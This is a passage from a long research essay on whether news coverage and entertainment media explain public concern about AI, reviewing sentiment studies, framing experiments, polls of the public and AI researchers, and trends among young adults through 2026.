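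Company leaders remained prominent as coverage became more negative. Chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the leading commentators in CARMA's sample. Stories that quoted chief executives were the most positive, except when they were about layoffs. Of the stories that linked a chief executive to job cuts and AI, 52% were negative and 18% were positive. Critical reporting may have contributed to the negative tone, but the executives had announced the cuts.

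CARMA's figures stop in June 2026, so they leave out Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September and the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's poll that month. Coverage has probably become more negative since, but nobody has yet published a comparable count.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Averages for a whole country can hide differences between its newspapers. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that, across 7,840 American articles, liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones. The liberal outlets included the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and the conservative ones included the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* (Virginia Tech, *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence may have everything to do*, 2023).

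The researchers attributed the gap to concern that AI would magnify social biases, which was stronger in the liberal outlets. The articles they studied ran from May 2019 to May 2021. During that period, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and coverage of AI became more negative afterwards as journalists became more alert to racial bias, including bias in software.

The difference may not be entirely political. The *Wall Street Journal* is a business newspaper, and a Dutch study found business newspapers more favourable to AI than general ones. Newspapers run different stories for readers interested in which companies will profit from AI than for those interested in whom it might harm.

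Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also stress different AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, right-leaning outlets focused most on criminals and other hostile users of AI, while left-leaning outlets emphasised economic, social and environmental harm. The researchers' software couldn't get past paywalls, so newspapers that rely on subscribers are probably underrepresented.

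Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differ more in emphasis than in tone. Paluch found that tone had declined by about the same small amount in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In Britain, one study found that right-leaning newspapers stressed investment and national security while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy, but a later study of headlines found no strong divide, according to Allaham and colleagues. Hostile coverage by one side's outlets therefore can't explain why people on both the left and the right are concerned about AI.

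### One headline, three measures

Studies often disagree because they measure different things. For example, they might classify this invented headline differently: "Safety board asks who is to blame if AI systems can't be switched off."

A simple sentiment tool counts emotional words. It might count "safety" as positive, "blame" as negative and no other words, and so score the headline as neutral. The program Paluch used works broadly in this way, by calculating the percentage of words in each category. More advanced software uses context and might give a different result, but it would still measure the language rather than the danger.

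A frame is the angle from which a headline or story presents its subject, in this case AI. Frost and Carter used the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet's list of eight frames for science news. One of them, "public accountability and governance", covers stories about who controls a technology and who answers for it. The headline fits that frame well and is critical of AI's makers, because it implies that nobody has accepted responsibility.

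A third researcher might ask whether the headline states a threat. Fast and Horvitz told their workers to look for humans losing control of powerful AI systems, and AI that nobody can switch off is a clear example, so by this measure the headline is alarming. All three researchers would have done their work correctly, but a newspaper full of such headlines would appear neutral in one study and frightening in another.

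Ordinary software can also misclassify a neutral headline as positive. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the example of a headline about Meta executives who are happy that their AI model performed well with a particular technique. The software would rate it positive because of the word "happy", but the news means little to anyone outside the company. The Rutgers researchers therefore rated headlines by their likely effect on the general public.

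However, ratings of effects depend partly on the rater's own opinion of AI. The same preprint describes AI as "no more dangerous than a math or statistics textbook" and counts calling it dangerous as a misrepresentation. Someone who starts from that premise will see an accurate warning as fear-mongering, while someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could mistake a reassuring headline for propaganda.

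Whether coverage became more negative between 2018 and 2024 depends on the measure. Fast and Horvitz noted that ordinary sentiment analysis doesn't capture optimism or pessimism about the future. In the articles Paluch studied, emotional tone became slightly more negative, while language about the future became slightly more hopeful. A journalist might, for example, describe an unpleasant lawsuit over AI and end with the medical advances the technology could bring.

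None of these measures assess whether a story is fair. Allaham and colleagues point to reporting on the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused thousands of parents. Articles about it would score as very negative, and they should, because what happened to the parents was terrible. A high negative score could therefore result from sensationalism or from honest reporting in a year when many bad things happened.

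### Why a few stories can matter more than the average

The Reuters Institute describes British headlines about generative AI that swung between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. The average sentiment score of such headlines might be near zero, although hardly any of them were calm. Google's magnitude figure addresses this problem, which studies can't detect if they report only an average score.

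Averages also don't account for how many people read each article. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI. Ninety-four are mildly cheerful, scoring +0.2, and 1,000 people read each of them. The other six are frightening, scoring −0.8, and 5,000 people read each. The average article scores +0.14, so a researcher who averages the articles' scores will call the coverage positive. But the frightening articles account for 30,000 of the 124,000 readings, and the average reading scores −0.04.

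The fivefold difference in readers that Weiss-Blatt reported comes from a single pair of articles by a *Guardian* writer, on the worst and best cases for AI, so it may not be typical. But Big Think describes research on news in general which suggests that negative, emotional headlines attract more clicks, and that editors who could see the click figures began to write more of them.

The example only partly supports blaming the media. Even with five times the readers, the frightening stories only cancel out the cheerful ones. To make what people read clearly negative, the frightening stories would have to reach many more people or be much more memorable. *TIME*'s "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover might have done both, since people who never opened the magazine could see it on a news-stand.

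*Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* makes the same argument by comparing alarming stories to a pinch of cyanide that kills someone despite being mixed into a large bowl of rice. The comparison shows that a small share can be enough to do harm, but cyanide is already known to be deadly in small doses. Researchers would need experiments on readers, rather than counts of articles, to find out whether a handful of alarming stories has a comparable effect on public opinion.

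### How the answer changes by period

In the decades before ChatGPT, news coverage of AI was not mostly negative, as far as anyone has measured. Researchers used software, paid readers and frame analysis, and none found that coverage was generally hostile. Witnesses told the House of Lords that inaccurate reporting had largely created the public's negative view of AI. They may have been right about particular articles, but they were wrong if they thought those articles were typical.

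From late 2022 to 2025, most studies that rated whole articles about AI found them neutral or positive, but the evidence on headlines is mixed. Frightening headlines had arguably become a regular part of the news, though it would be an exaggeration to say they dominated it.

The claim that news coverage of AI is negative is closer to the truth in 2026 than it has ever been, although positive stories still outnumbered negative ones in the first half of the year. People have made this complaint since 2015, but the coverage they objected to then was mostly favourable. Garvey and Maskal's result does not describe today's news. Much of the recent bad news is about real lawsuits, layoffs and wars.

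## Do coverage and publicity change what people think?

News coverage of AI has become more negative, but it can only be to blame for public concern if it changes what people think. Many people assume it does. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future* (2026) describes research concluding that optimistic or pessimistic media framing strongly influences people's expectations of AI.

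Researchers have surveyed opinions of AI far more often than they have tested what changes them. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies published since 2011. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, which record what people think, and 12.4% (about 31 studies) used survey experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and compare their answers, so a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the message caused it.

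### A sentence of hope or fear

In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested two common ways of framing AI on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that some people think AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Another read that some people think AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both frames, and a fourth read neither. The researchers then asked whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

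| Sentence shown | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The only statistically significant difference was between the hopeful sentence and the frightening one, and it was 0.18 points, less than 5% of the scale. Neither sentence produced a significantly different score from no sentence, so a warning about the end of humanity had little effect on support for AI, and perhaps none.

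News might have a larger effect than this. Bingaman and colleagues showed people one sentence once, whereas newspapers repeat their messages for years and add names and details. But the participants answered immediately, before they could forget the sentence or hear someone disagree with it. The definition everybody read may also have mattered, since it described computers as able to think for themselves, which is already a slightly science-fictional idea. The score also measures support rather than worry, and someone could become more nervous about AI and still want their government to pay for research on it.

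For the master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) had tested a longer text, giving each of 176 students at an American university one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. The hopeful version described better medical treatment. The worrying version described insurers who might charge customers more if they seemed depressed, and employers who might give bored staff extra work. A third version contained both sets of passages, and a fourth contained neither. All four groups reported about the same amount of fear, thought AI about equally safe and were about equally worried that machines could threaten the human race.

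The one exception was that students whose article covered both the benefits and the dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic than the others. Obozintsev suggested that people who already have doubts about AI trust an article more if it mentions the dangers. That is plausible, but the thesis contains more than thirty statistical tests of the two frames, and one or two would probably look significant even if the frames had no effect.

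The thesis is evidence against a single article having a large effect, at least on students, but it doesn't rule out a small one. With about 44 students per version, the experiment would usually have missed a difference as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found. Obozintsev also didn't check whether the students had read the article.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 online participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite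 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. This is the best experimental evidence that frightening news can change what people think about AI. But the ratings measured what people believed AI could do, and someone might raise that estimate slightly without worrying about it.

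Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test whether talk of remote catastrophes distracts people from the harm AI is doing now, as some of the Lords committee's witnesses complained. If it does, people who had just read about extinction should have rated present harms as less serious than the control group did.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
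|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 (uncertain) | +0.11 (uncertain) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (uncertain) |

The results marked "uncertain" could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they ran. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment only just failed that standard, and alone would have supported the complaint. But the third experiment had more participants and found no drop. In most of the other comparisons, people who had read about extinction rated present harms slightly higher, if anything.

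Frightening headlines therefore seem to add a worry without displacing existing ones. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. But the experiments can't show how institutions are affected. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about extinction might still affect which risks governments regulate and which research gets funded, even if they don't distract ordinary readers.

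Some campaigners have reached a similar view of what worries people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, looked at how to get the public more engaged with AI policy. They reported that concern rises when messages are about job losses, damaged relationships or mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting engagement. Campaigners have no obvious reason to play down a message that works, so their preference for everyday harms deserves some weight. If they are right, an editor who dropped every story about killer robots might still be publishing the stories that worry readers more.

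### Pictures and films

Bingaman and colleagues also tested the complaint about Terminator stills. Some participants saw pictures of a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the films' computer network) and Ultron, a robot villain from the *Avengers* series. Others saw pictures of Apple's Siri and an Amazon smart speaker, pictures of two friendly household robots, or no pictures. The pictures made no detectable difference by themselves.

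The pictures did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the Pandora's box sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and the speaker with the social progress sentence. This gap is much larger than the gap between the sentences alone, but comparing the highest and lowest of sixteen small groups exaggerates the difference. A Terminator picture may do no harm above a dull story about chess software, but it might make an alarming story a little more alarming.

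Watching whole films could have a stronger effect than looking at a still. Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Only 228 (19%) thought AI could take over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than anyone else. They were more likely to think AI could replace human jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

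Whether people found the films realistic mattered more than whether they relied on them. Among those who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically, 24% believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who thought the depictions unrealistic. Nader and colleagues call this difference significant, but a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be chance. Those who found the films realistic were also much more optimistic about AI's future and less likely to expect it to replace jobs, so any effect the films had was not simply to make people afraid.

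These answers depend on people knowing where their ideas came from, which they often don't. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used a less direct method, asking the same 1,936 Americans who took part in the framing experiment what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers, a much larger share than Cave and colleagues had found in Britain, but only 35 people mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. Those who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as those who didn't.

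Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of these people again about six months later. Overall, how often people watched science fiction did not predict whether their support for AI had risen or fallen. But among regular viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues became less supportive than those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suspect that menacing machines make for better conversation than helpful ones. Regular viewers who closely followed technology news instead became more supportive. These combined effects were small, adding less than 1% to what the researchers could explain about people's later opinions.

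### Do worried people choose worrying news?

Suppose a survey finds that people who read a lot about the dangers of AI are more worried than people who don't. The articles may have worried them, or they may have looked for the articles because they were already worried, which is called reverse causation. Something else could also cause both the worry and the reading. For example, an illustrator who is losing commissions to image generators has reason to worry about AI and to read about it.

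To help with this problem, Brewer and colleagues interviewed the same people in March 2020 and again that autumn. They compared people who had held similar opinions in March and checked whether their news habits that month predicted their autumn opinions, which can't have caused the earlier habits. People who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive of AI, on the same 0-to-4 scale, than people who seldom followed it.

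This is stronger evidence than a single survey provides, but it isn't proof. People who were already becoming more positive about AI in March might have been reading about gadgets for that reason, and over a third of the original sample did not take part in the second interview.

The result supports the claim that coverage changes opinion, but suggests that technology news in 2020 was making people friendlier towards AI. That fits the tone of the news at the time. Brewer and colleagues found the social progress frame in 55% of 114 stories from major American newspapers and broadcasters, and the Pandora's box frame in 33%. If favourable coverage improved opinions of AI in 2020, the darker coverage of 2026 may be making them worse.

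When Brewer and colleagues asked people to give their first thoughts about AI in their own words, 13% of the answers fitted the Pandora's box frame and 9% fitted social progress. Dangers therefore came up more often than benefits, the reverse of the pattern in the news. Perhaps people remembered the frightening third of the stories better. They may also have drawn on their jobs, their conversations or a general suspicion of new technology.

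In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) studied news habits after ChatGPT's release. They asked representative samples of American adults in February 2024 and February 2025 about AI scientists, including whether these scientists were trustworthy and whether their work had unintended consequences. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers they could predict from political ideology and choice of media.

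| Views of | Predicted by ideology alone | Predicted by ideology and media |
|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists, 2023 | 31% | 49% |
| Scientists in general, 2025 | 17% | 38% |
| AI scientists, 2024 | 7% | 17% |
| AI scientists, 2025 | 2% | 7% |

The news people follow strongly predicts their opinion of climate scientists but only weakly predicts their opinion of AI scientists. Part of this weak link is also the opposite of what we would expect if media coverage were to blame for fear of AI, because people who used more centrist news outlets or more social media had slightly better opinions of AI scientists.

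Walter and colleagues recorded people's media habits in March 2023, nearly two years before the last survey, and some of those habits must have changed. But the 2023 answers still predicted opinions of scientists in general quite well in 2025, so their age can't fully explain the weak result on AI. A person may also respect AI scientists but fear what companies do with their work.

A larger problem is that this method can only detect differences between audiences. If Fox News, CNN and TikTok all carried equally alarming stories about AI, their audiences might become equally alarmed. People's choice of media wouldn't predict how alarmed they were, even if the media had caused all of the alarm. This is a real possibility for AI, since Paluch found that the tone of coverage changed by about the same amount in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Walter and colleagues leave open whether the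 link between media and opinion is causal.

### How much concern could coverage explain?

Small effects can add up if people read about AI every week. The following calculation is only an illustration, and most of its assumptions favour the media explanation.

Support for AI was 0.09 points lower among people who read the Pandora's box sentence than among those who read no sentence, though the difference may have been due to chance. It is about a tenth of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves about four people in every hundred from one side of the middle to the other. If the effect is real and a negative news story has the same effect, one story would raise the share of its readers who are concerned about AI by about 4 percentage points.

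If a typical adult reads five stories about AI a month, and 28% of them are negative, as in CARMA's sample for the first half of 2026, that adult reads 1.4 negative stories a month. If each adds 4 points, together they add 5.6 points. This estimate assumes that positive stories have no effect.

The final assumption is that half of the accumulated effect fades each month. Coverage would then account for 5.6 points of concern after one month and 8.4 after two (half of the first 5.6 plus another 5.6). The total would rise more slowly each month and level off at 11.2 points. In Pew's poll of June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, so coverage would explain just over a fifth of that concern.

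| Change to the assumptions | Concern due to coverage | Share of the 52% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 points | 22% |
| Nine-tenths of the effect fades each month | 6.2 points | 12% |
| People read ten stories a month | 22.4 points | 43% |
| Nothing fades for a year | 67.2 points | more than all of it |
| Positive stories reassure as much as negative ones alarm | below zero | none |

How quickly the effects fade matters a great deal. If they never faded, a year of news would produce more concern than the polls have found, so either the effects fade or the tenth frightening story adds much less than the first. Bingaman and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of their sentences and recommended that others study how long it lasts.

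Positive stories, which made up 47% of CARMA's sample, matter nearly as much. If they were as persuasive as the negative ones, coverage would be reducing public concern. Bad news may well make a stronger impression than good news, but the difference would have to be considerable for coverage to increase concern.

For coverage to explain more than half of the 52%, a typical adult would have to read about twelve AI stories a month, be unaffected by the cheerful ones, and be affected as much by the last frightening story as by the first. These are strong assumptions. They could all hold, especially if frightening stories reach more readers than others do, but the experiments so far don't support all of them.

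### Do explanations and debate reassure people?

The experiments give at most modest support to the idea that better messages would reduce concern. Bingaman and colleagues' hopeful sentence raised support for AI by 0.09 points compared with no sentence, and the frightening one lowered it by the same amount. The increase may also have been due to chance. In Obozintsev's experiment, the purely hopeful article did not make students feel any safer.

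Explaining what AI is may work better than praising it. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested several definitions of AI on members of the public. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The two best definitions helped people see that AI detects patterns in data and made them less inclined to think of it as conscious.

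So a short explanation can correct a science-fictional idea of AI, but it may not calm people. Someone who learns that a hiring program copies patterns from past decisions may stop imagining a malicious robot and start worrying about the prejudices of the managers who made those decisions.

Researchers have studied the connection between knowledge and attitudes for much longer in other areas of science. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science in general, which gives the deficit model some support. But the connection varied considerably between scientific fields. It may also be another case of reverse causation, since people who like science have more reason to learn about it.

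In 2003 the British government sponsored a national public debate on GM crops called "GM Nation?". It included several hundred local meetings and produced about 37,000 completed questionnaires, most of them opposed to the crops. People who choose to attend a meeting about GM crops are not typical of the public, so the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out more and then met again.

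According to the debate's official report, learning more made a group of 77 people readier to accept that GM technology might have some benefits, for instance in medicine or for poor countries. But it also hardened their concerns and made them more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects. A group that size, with no comparison group, can't show how information affects a whole country. Still, the outcome was the opposite of what the deficit model predicts, and it fits what Marris and colleagues had heard in their focus groups.

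### The AI industry's publicity in 2026

Technology companies have been trying to improve public opinion of AI on a much larger scale than any experiment. In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (July 2026), Branch described several new projects as the start of a "rehabilitation campaign". Meta was launching an academy to train tradespeople to build data centres. Anthropic was creating Claude Corps, which would place young people in non-profits to encourage them to use AI. OpenAI and Microsoft were working together to train teachers.

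Branch, who directs AI policy at the advocacy group Public Citizen, predicted that none of this would win back the public's trust, because people object to what the companies have done, not how they describe it. This applies Krugman's argument about distrust to publicity. Branch lists grievances, including layoffs and the use of artists' work without permission, but offers no measurements of opinion before and after the projects began, so this is a committed critic's forecast and doesn't show that the campaign failed.

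The national polls can't settle the matter either. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in Pew's February poll as in AP-NORC's September poll, which came after the companies' announcements. But the two polls are hard to compare because they offered different choices of answer. By late September people had also heard about rogue AI agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the September figure might have been higher without the publicity.

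Besides publicising AI, these projects can benefit people directly. Someone who trains as an electrician at Meta's academy and finds work at a data centre may think better of AI because they have gained from it. That would support the Lords committee's advice to share the benefits of AI, not Schmidt's complaint that the industry markets them badly.

Election spending is even harder to interpret as a test of persuasion. A political group funded by AI companies can help friendly candidates win by advertising about taxes or crime without mentioning AI. The election result would not show whether voters had become more or less worried about AI. To learn that, researchers would have to ask voters about AI before and after they saw the advertisements, and compare them with similar voters who saw none.

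Companies could run the same kind of test on their own commercials. They could show them only in randomly chosen cities, then poll people in those cities and in others a week later and again after several months. If concern fell and stayed down where the commercials ran, this would show that publicity can reduce concern, but not that the concern was unwarranted.

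## Does concern follow harm and experience?

In experiments, single messages about AI have changed people's opinions only slightly, so public concern may have another cause. If that cause is the risk itself, people should name harms that exist, worry more when harms or credible warnings increase, worry more if they are more exposed, and worry about as much as the danger warrants. Researchers can't randomly assign people to lose a job to AI, so almost all the evidence on these points comes from polls, which are harder to interpret than experiments.

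### What people say worries them

The paired Pew surveys by McClain and colleagues provide the closest comparison of public and expert worries. In August 2024, they asked 5,410 American adults how concerned they were about seven possible problems. Between August and October, they asked 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts the same question. All the experts were authors or speakers at AI conferences.

| Extremely or very concerned about | US public | AI experts |
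|---|---|---|
| People using AI to impersonate others | about 78% | about 65% |
| Misuse of personal information | about 70% | about 60% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | about 58% | about 52% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The public and the experts agree about bias and nearly agree about inaccurate information, but they differ widely on jobs and human connection. The list did not include a robot uprising, so the answers can't show how many people fear one. The nearest question was whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years, which about 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought extremely or very likely. Respondents could have had in mind anything from killer drones to mass unemployment.

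Several of these problems already exist. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53.3% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. Amazon's hiring program is a well-known case of bias. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) lists lawsuits over companies' use of other people's writing, code and pictures to train AI. Job loss is harder to document, because a company may cut staff for several reasons.

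The British public's concerns show a similar overlap with those of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares its summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world with a 2023 government survey of the British public. Asked how AI might harm people's lives, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service.

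Researchers know the technology from their work, and people who blame the media usually assume that such knowledge protects against exaggerated fears. If it does, these three worries are probably not exaggerated, even though researchers read the same news as everybody else.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% about malicious use, 8.8% about misinformation and 7.1% about jobs. One researcher dismissed a "SkyNet-like scenario" and feared what people would do with much stupider systems. The 3.4% depends on how the team sorted the answers, however. Another 4% were about keeping AI under human control and 1% about people losing their agency, which some readers would also count as existential risk.

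A 2023 survey led by Katja Grace gives a different impression. It asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, much as the survey Alexander cites did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the resulting headlines, which said researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and suggests the survey may have been biased towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are.

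The two results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. A driver can accept that she might die in a crash and still worry more about the cost of car repairs. Likewise, researchers who put the chance of extinction at 5% could name misinformation as their main concern because it is already happening.

Researchers and the public differ much more about AI's benefits. In the British survey, 36% of the public said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of the researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 40.9% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public.

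This weakens the claim that the media have exaggerated the dangers, although it fits Eric Schmidt's complaint that the industry has failed to explain the benefits. The experts may also expect a larger share of those benefits. In the Pew surveys, 76% of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups may be right about their own prospects, since AI could benefit a well-paid engineer and harm a call-centre worker.

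### Concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In three of those polls, it also asked how much they had heard or read about AI.

| Pew poll | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Had heard or read "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
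| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | no figure |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 26% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 33% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | no figure |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | no figure |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in less than eight months, from mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, to the following summer. Many events in that period could have made people more concerned. Millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in May, partly over AI, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about AI's dangers. In June a New York judge fined two lawyers who had cited fake court cases generated by ChatGPT, and *TIME* published a cover about the end of humanity.

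Attitudes changed at about the same time in Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023 about using AI in seven kinds of decisions. The share who found it "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. The share of Swiss news stories mentioning AI roughly tripled during the boom in generative AI. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), part of a 32-country study, also describes a sudden shift in attitudes between 2022 and 2023 and little change since.

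The events of that period also produced the extra coverage, so we can't tell from timing alone whether the events or the coverage changed people's minds. The Swiss survey is also harder to interpret because its questions were about AI in decision-making, and ChatGPT is a chatbot. People may have learned from chatbots that AI makes confident mistakes, or they may have unfairly extended a dislike of chatbots to quite different systems.

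The years since 2023 are more informative, because attention to AI and concern about it stopped rising together. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, while concern rose by 14. Over the following year, that share rose by another 7 points, but concern did not rise. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, the negative share of the coverage Sanchis describes more than doubled, while concern in the United States rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. Sanchis's figures cover dozens of countries, so the comparison with American concern is imperfect. Still, if the amount or tone of coverage were the main cause of concern, concern should have kept climbing.

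The flat trend is also a problem for the risk explanation. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and reports of lawsuits and layoffs multiplied, but Americans as a whole were no more concerned. One possible reason is that Pew asks whether concern or excitement is stronger. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer in 2026 even if their concern had doubled.

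Questions about particular risks can detect such changes. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew's latest poll came before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the other warnings of autumn 2026, so it can't show whether these events affected opinion.

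### Young adults and the job market

The steady national figure conceals opposite changes among younger and older people, which McClain and Park's figures reveal.

| | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| More concerned than excited, 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| More concerned than excited, 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
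| More concerned than excited, 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |
| Expect fewer jobs because of AI, 2024 | 61% | 66% | 69% | 58% |
| Expect fewer jobs because of AI, 2026 | 73% | 74% | 72% | 63% |

Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64. A single national mood, whether it came from films or news coverage, would not produce that pattern. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026) reports that in February 2026, younger adults were also more likely than older ones to expect AI to affect them personally for the worse.

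Young adults may have good reason to worry about work. In November 2026, Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than expected from the pre-pandemic trend. The researchers attributed the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. A shortage of openings is hardest on people looking for their first job. The report came out five months after Pew's poll, so it can't have caused the worry that Pew measured, but young people could already have noticed that employers weren't replying to their applications.

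This is the best evidence that concern follows exposure to a harm, but it has gaps. AI is only a possible cause of the missing jobs. If employers stopped hiring for other reasons and graduates blamed AI, their concern would be real but would not reflect a risk from AI. Young adults also tend to get more of their news from social media, where they may have seen more alarming posts than their parents did.

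People over 65 don't fit the pattern. They have the least to fear from a bad job market and are the least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet 59% of them are more concerned than excited about AI. They may be worried about fraud or their grandchildren's prospects, but Pew's figures don't show why.

### Other people who are more exposed

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 adults in Britain about AI. In Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, Roshni Modhvadia, one of the survey's authors, reports that Black and Asian people were "a lot more concerned" about some tools, including facial recognition in policing. She adds that such tools disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. This is what the risk explanation predicts, although these groups may also distrust the police for reasons unrelated to AI.

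The difference seems to apply to particular uses of AI, not to AI in general. When Pew asked Americans in 2024 whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them, 45% of White adults and 39% of Black adults expected harm. A Black Londoner might therefore object strongly to police cameras but have no special objection to chatbots, and polls about "AI" as a whole would not show this.

Women who work in AI are a useful test because they know as much about the technology as their male colleagues. Among researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues what worried them most, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias. Among Pew's experts, women were also far more worried than men about bias, but about equally worried about job loss and impersonation, so they weren't more anxious about everything. Women have more reason to fear a system that learned from decisions favouring men. But the female experts were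 also more worried about inaccurate information, which isn't obviously a greater danger to women.

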